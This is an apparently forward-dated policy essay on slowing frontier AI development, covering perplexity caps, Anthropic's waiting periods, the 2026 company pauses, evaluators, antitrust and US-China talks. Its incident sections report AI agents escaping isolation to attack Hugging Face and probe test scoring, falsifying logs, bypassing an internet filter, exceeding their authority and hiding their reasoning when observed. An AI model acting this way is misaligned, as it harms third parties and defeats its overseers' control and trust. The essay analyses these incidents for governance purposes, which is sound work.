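Comparing companies is also difficult. Pachocki warns that they use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. They also cut text into different fragments, which alone can change the score. Suppose one model cuts a passage into 250 fragments and has an average log-perplexity of 0.8 per fragment, while another cuts it into 200 fragments and averages 1.0. The second model looks worse, but both totals are 200 (250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0), so the models predict the passage equally well.

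Dividing the total by the length of the text corrects for this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting scores that way. Microsoft has published a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for one of its models, which it could do only because it has access to OpenAI's test text and splits text the same way. Other companies would need a shared text that none of them had trained on, and someone they trusted to run the test.

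OpenAI's reason for wanting common limits fits the view that competition drives haste. Altman and Brockman complain that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They want rules that do not disadvantage more cautious developers. A limit that everyone observed would remove the reward for exceeding it, though developers could still race to reach it first.

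The proposal does not yet specify a number, a date or who would enforce it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) contrasts it with Amodei's, which would let a government agency block dangerous models. An earlier OpenAI plan had similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it depended on threshold definitions and assessors that did not yet exist, and that the plan's evaluator could not stop a deployment.

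The first criterion may also be hard to meet. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. If OpenAI applied the criterion strictly, the first threshold might stop development for a long time, giving every developer a commercial reason to argue for a looser interpretation.

### Anthropic's waiting periods

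Amodei's proposals come closer to restricting a technique. In an essay published the same day as OpenAI's statement, he promised that Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small first step. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

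Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to give researchers time to study each model before it affects the next. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

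He presents the waiting period as a way to set a limit within a broad range of activities. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and few people would want to ban that. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns against policies that treat all use of AI in AI research as dangerous, though its author would support laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. A waiting period goes further than such laws because it also stops people from using a new model as an assistant, but only for a time, and they can keep using the previous model.

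A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days because work continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of W days delays the next model by W × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
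| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait barely slows research when a new model helps little with it, and slows it much more when the model helps a lot. The effect of a compute cap does not vary in this way. The wait also limits how often a model can improve its successor, to about 26 times a year if the wait is 14 days, six times if it is 60 days and four times if it is 90 days.

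Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and generously assumes that research stops completely during each wait. The promise would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, or 42 days if each new model doubled the speed of research. With the 90-day legal wait, the gain under the same doubling would be 270 days, or about nine months.

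Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei thinks that if it did, others would build the same systems with less care. Whichever of them is right, a short wait gains little time. Its effect on haste depends more on how it changes the reward for being first than on how many days it lasts.

### What a lead is worth under a waiting period

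A waiting period between model generations could weaken the fear that self-improving AI will make a small lead permanent. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one seven weeks behind the other. If models eventually needed only three days to build a successor, the leader could complete about 16 generations in those seven weeks. A 14-day wait would lengthen each generation to 17 days and cut the lead to about three generations. A 60-day wait would cut it to less than one.

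The lead is still seven weeks in each case, but the gap in capability is much smaller. Today, when a new generation takes months, the wait would make little difference to that gap. It would mainly change what developers and governments expect to happen later, and those expectations are part of why they hurry now. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, racing alone is worth 4 to someone who expects a decisive advantage and 3 to someone who doubts it. A reliable waiting period would give racers a reason to value racing alone at closer to 3.

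Recursive self-improvement is a special case among restrictions on techniques. A ban on one type of weapon usually redirects a rivalry without ending it. But if the fear is that a rival will pull irreversibly ahead by using AI to speed up AI research, limiting that use addresses the fear directly. The advantage comes from the technique itself, and human researchers are a poor substitute once models can do the same work many times faster.

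A speed limit reduces the reward for getting ahead only if it binds everyone who might win. Anthropic's 14 days bind only Anthropic, so OpenAI can still expect the full reward, and Anthropic's investors have one more reason to worry about falling behind. An American law would cover the companies whose leads over one another last a few weeks, and commercial pressure is strongest among them. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, so nobody can yet expect a law to reduce the reward.

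A national law would do less to reduce fear of China, and might increase it. If each new American model made research 1.5 times as fast, but developers had to wait 90 days to use it, they would lose 30 days per generation. Seven generations would use up a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American models and would get each new one later. But an official who believes that China is racing to build a superintelligence would consider only the months that American developers lost.

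Developers could also weaken the rule by working around its definitions. Companies now improve one pretrained base model through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, so it is not obvious when training ends and the waiting period begins. A company could use an unfinished version for research and declare the model complete later. It could also divide one large advance into several small ones, none "significantly" better than the last. An agency could prevent both by applying the rule to unfinished models and comparing each model with the version researchers were using when the last waiting period began, but it would need detailed knowledge of the company's work.

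### Safety exemptions and outside checks

Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day rule, and Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for such work in the legal wait. Mynavi News reports that only models Anthropic has judged safe for internal use can do this work during the 14 days. There is a good case for the exemption, because a better model may be the best tool for finding flaws in the company's defences, and safety researchers would get to use it before their colleagues.

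But safety research and capability research overlap. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. They presented it as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later became one of the main methods used to train ChatGPT. A project to stop a model from cheating on its training tasks can also produce better tasks, which make the next model more capable.

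A company could also do a lot of exempt work in fourteen days. An essay by Institute for Progress researchers on the blog Noahpinion describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. Each had five to seven days. A new model could therefore finish two projects of that length before the wait ended, and the company could apply what it learned to capability research on the fifteenth day.

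Anthropic decides for itself which projects qualify. Tech Trenches objects that the company has not promised to record which jobs used the new model, to publish that record or to let outsiders check the 14 days. The blog's author compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents, which one of his own agents ignored twice even though they were in capitals.

A record of computing jobs would make checking easier. Safety work took up about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in July 2026. If that share rose to 40 per cent during every wait and then fell back, an evaluator would have good reason to ask what the exempt projects were. An evaluator inside the company could also read a sample of the model's work. This would require wide access, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access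 they promised.

Checks between countries would be much harder, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its models are searching for security flaws or designing their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a wider slowdown, and Scientific American reports the company's view that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Under one such treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors cannot watch a company refrain from using a model. They could at most examine logs, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep a second copy of the model elsewhere.

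OpenAI's approach avoids part of this difficulty. If developers agreed on a minimum log-perplexity, the limit would apply to the resulting model, so an inspector would not need to know whether people or AI had done the research, or whether a project counted as safety work. Pachocki prefers it partly for that reason. He expects that AI could produce a sudden run of pretraining discoveries as early as 2027, and his measure would capture them however the company made them. It would miss improvements in reasoning and later training, but a waiting period would still delay those. A law combining the two would leave developers fewer substitutes than either rule alone, though it would still depend on companies disclosing every model they had trained.

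## Slowdowns, outside checks and US-China talks in 2026

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026 without being legally required to. These slowdowns offer a rough test of what usually keeps companies from slowing. If competition is the obstacle, a company that slows alone should lose customers or its place among the leading companies. If investors are the obstacle, it should have trouble raising money. If official doctrine is the obstacle, it should face government pressure to carry on.

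The test is biased, because outsiders hear about the delays that companies judged acceptable and seldom about those that managers rejected. Even if no pause in 2026 set a company back much, a long one might.

| Company and period | Trigger | What it held back | Rivals' releases in or near the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring to June | Mythos could help hackers | Public release of Mythos | Meta's Muse Spark |
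| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6, an experimental DeepSeek model |
| Anthropic, August | Safety and security problems in testing and training | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training tasks, for several weeks | The same models, then GPT-6 Astra |
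| OpenAI, from late September | Agents that got past internet controls | Tool-using work with its most capable models | Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, October | A model that exceeded its authority in tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Fable 5.2, in November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Precaution | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Too early to judge |

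### Anthropic withholds Mythos

Anthropic had a working version of Mythos by March 2026, when METR evaluated it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the company let selected organisations try a preview but kept the model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Fable 5, which The Decoder describes as the first public model in the Mythos class, came out in June, more than two months after METR's evaluation.

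In this case a capability advance made a company slow down. Mythos was worth buying because it was good at finding software flaws, but that skill also made it dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic gave up some sales but little of its technical lead, because its own researchers could keep using the model.

Meta launched Muse Spark in April, while most customers could not buy Mythos. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, and the company filed a draft prospectus in early June. Revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos had been on general sale, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

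### The Hugging Face attack

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were each supposed to work in isolation, but between the 11th and 13th they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. They also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

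Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September because of this attack and the faster pace of progress. The attack did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can test that forecast, but it rests on the reasonable point that the swarm's limited ability, not good behaviour, kept the damage small in July.

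The attack doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was hasty. The company's isolation measures failed, but there is no public evidence that they would have been better without competitors. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The two companies may have made similar mistakes because both were in a hurry, or because this kind of testing is new and hard.

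### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI responded on 7 August by stopping internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet tighter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Astra began to reach customers six days after that run restarted.

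If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a company that stopped work completely for two weeks would have a model that handles tasks about 8 per cent shorter than it otherwise would. OpenAI probably lost less, because it paused only some of its work.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said within days that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, pointed to this incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

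The Wall Street Journal then reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI probably gave up more in this slowdown than in its others, because it was about to sell the product.

Competitors kept releasing new models after the escape. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group. In early September, Astra had shared first place with 53 points on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 led with 58.

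OpenAI apparently kept its investors despite losing its place at the top. The day after the Journal's report, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though investors may not agree to that valuation. The same day, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from the more than $40 billion reported in August. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two figures may not count the same things, but neither is evidence that customers left because of the pauses. The attack caused OpenAI more visible trouble than the pauses did, including a Senate inquiry.

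Other companies slowed down too. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called the delay a precaution and said no particular breach had prompted it, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* Anthropic may wait longer if its safety and security work has not gone well enough by January.

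UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to that work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing and better monitoring.

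The internal delay could slow self-improvement more than holding back a public release would, because it stops employees from using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has much the same effect.

The pretraining delay is a limited step. Anthropic continues research and development on a smaller scale, and it can still improve its existing base model with reinforcement learning. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so customers already had new models to buy. If the delay reduces sales, it will do so months later, when the next base model would have been ready.

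Amodei nevertheless describes six weeks as significant, because often only a few months separate the leading American companies.

Anthropic's shares reportedly rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying them that day, which could explain the rise. The share price would be a poor measure of the delay's cost in any case. If the delay cost Anthropic six weeks of revenue, the loss would be about $7.8 billion at its third-quarter rate, or 0.4 per cent of the value of a $2 trillion company. Ordinary daily changes in the share price could hide a loss that small. Investors probably cared more about whether the delay meant that Anthropic was in trouble or that it was well run.

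These cases suggest that a leading company can slow down for some weeks without losing its customers or funding. The usual argument about competition would lead us to expect larger losses. OpenAI did lose first place on an index, but a new model from Anthropic might have taken it anyway. Doctrine did not stop the pauses either, even though Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

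Fudenberg and Koh's model offers one explanation, in which a company slows down even if its rival races, provided the danger is great enough. Most of the slowdowns followed a danger the company had seen in its own systems. But none of the completed slowdowns lasted long enough to show whether a company would permanently give up a lead, and it is much harder to act on a danger that has not yet appeared in a test.

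### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

More than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to a Bloomberg report listed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. They asked the American government for tools to pace AI development and support for a global effort to manage the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The signatories were trying to deal with competition between their employers. A manager can tell an employee who wants longer tests that a rival won't wait, but that argument no longer works if the government makes everyone wait. Employees also have some power, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced Altman's return in 2023. But the letter asks the government to act and commits no company to anything, so there is no compliance to check, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it.

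Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access to work on site. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He wrote that these steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they have. It does not mean halting training.

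By November he had expanded this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Anthropic says it already follows early versions of them voluntarily.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators such as METR would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

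Outside evaluators could weaken two drivers of haste. Inside a company, a manager who wants to cut a test short has to consider that an outsider will notice. Evaluators could also give a company evidence that a rival has slowed down, which would make it easier for that company to slow down too. This requires each company to trust the other's evaluators, and the evaluators to be free to report what they see.

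Some promises would be easy to check. Anyone who can read the job schedule for Anthropic's data centres can see whether a large pretraining run has begun. It would be harder to tell whether the company was testing for as long as it would if it had no competitors, since managers may honestly disagree about how much testing is enough.

Amodei compares evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and had to let the company redact its report. On-site evaluators can also miss a problem or find it too late, and bank supervision itself has a mixed record. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives, although dozens of government examiners worked at the bank.

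### Industry coordination and antitrust law

A joint slowdown would address competition more directly than any promise by a single company. But Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

American antitrust law complicates any agreement between AI companies to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like one. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the Court held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

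This suspicion of joint slowdowns is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay developing pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement. If the allegation was true, the companies saved money by slowing down together while the public breathed dirtier air.

Common safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than a common limit on the pace of development, since many industries already have such standards. A company can also delay a model on its own and hope that others follow, as long as it makes no deal with them. The simplest way to make a common limit binding is for Congress to write it into law. The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they keep to an approved plan. Both options would need the support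 of the US government, which has called AI a race.

Evaluators inside each company could check whether it was keeping to the limit. Without them, a company could announce a slowdown and keep training, and its competitors might not find out until its next release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

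The signatories set some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls, including some to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

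The accord mainly addresses incentives inside companies. An auditor and a board committee give cautious employees someone to report concerns to, and a director who must review the controls has a reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. The controls on unexpected access also address the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders will see whether a company names an auditor by the end of the year, but may not learn what the auditor finds. None of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to publish the findings or hold back a model because of them. The company also chooses its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client. The accord would do more to reduce haste if an unfavourable audit automatically delayed a release.

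### What the talks with China had produced by December

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open talks on AI between their governments. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first meeting took place in September.

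When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange of views in or by November.

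Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

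Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what these would be or when they would apply.

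Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The public results by early December were a dialogue, plans for an incident channel, an understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. The governments had published no limit on training, no threshold for reporting an incident and no arrangement for inspections. They expected another summit in Miami later that month.

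The incident channel could affect what each government believes about the other, but mainly in a crisis. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could stop them from retaliating. According to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. OpenAI needed several days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a government that relied on its companies could easily send the warning too late.

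The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but kept building missiles. A channel for AI incidents could similarly prevent a war without making anyone test a model for longer. Neither side would learn from it how close the other was to a breakthrough. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected could do more to reduce haste, because a developer with a better test may be able to check a model faster. But neither side would learn from the exchange whether the other was using the methods.

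Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The game models give this view some support, since in them a small gap makes cutting corners more tempting. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

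The understanding about military decisions concerns doctrine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They also have not defined a "major" operation or said how much a person has to do. Approval within a few seconds might be enough, as it might be under many limits on autonomous weapons. Bessent said that the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

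Trump's promise of guardrails changed his language more than his policy. He had long maintained that regulation would help China win. At the same briefing, he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and to penalise companies that built them abroad. His government may accept a few shared rules, but it still wants to build as fast as possible and has not yet prioritised checks over speed.

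### Criticism of pacing

Some critics see pacing as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has often faced this accusation. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and the accord's signatories include the industry's largest companies. Anthropic also did not sign an open letter, backed by nearly every other major technology company, that asked the administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an obvious interest in limits on free ones.

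A limit on frontier development would help the leading companies less than this criticism implies, because the others would catch up while the leaders had to wait. Anthropic's June proposals would also have exempted smaller developers. The criticism is more convincing where a rule imposes the same fixed costs on every developer, or where the leading companies help decide who gets a licence.

Others suspect that Anthropic's motive was publicity. It filed its draft prospectus in early June, Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, and the company sold its shares in November. A reputation for care may well have helped the sale. The six-week delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei announced it eleven days after trading began, when Anthropic already had the money. But a listed company still has a share price to protect. A short delay makes it look responsible with little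 harm to its business, so only a much more damaging delay would settle whether the motive was publicity.

A pause is also difficult to prove, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. OpenAI's September pause covered tool use "defined broadly", and the company decided what that included. Anthropic decides what counts as smaller-scale research. Until evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission, the public has to take most of these pauses on trust.

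Chinese critics object to combining pacing with export controls. In November Amodei asked the United States to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Global Times had already called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, similarly wrote in June that an earlier essay of his read like a "Cold War playbook". It described his idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

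The offer looks lopsided from Beijing, because China would agree to slow down while the United States kept it from buying the chips it needs to catch up. Amodei's plan is consistent if, as he argues, democracies need a lead to have time to be careful, but it gives the Chinese government little reason to join.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States can slow down without waiting for China, because Chinese companies would slow down too if they had weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This may reassure American officials who fear losing the lead, but Chinese officials could read it as confirmation that an American slowdown is another way to keep China behind.
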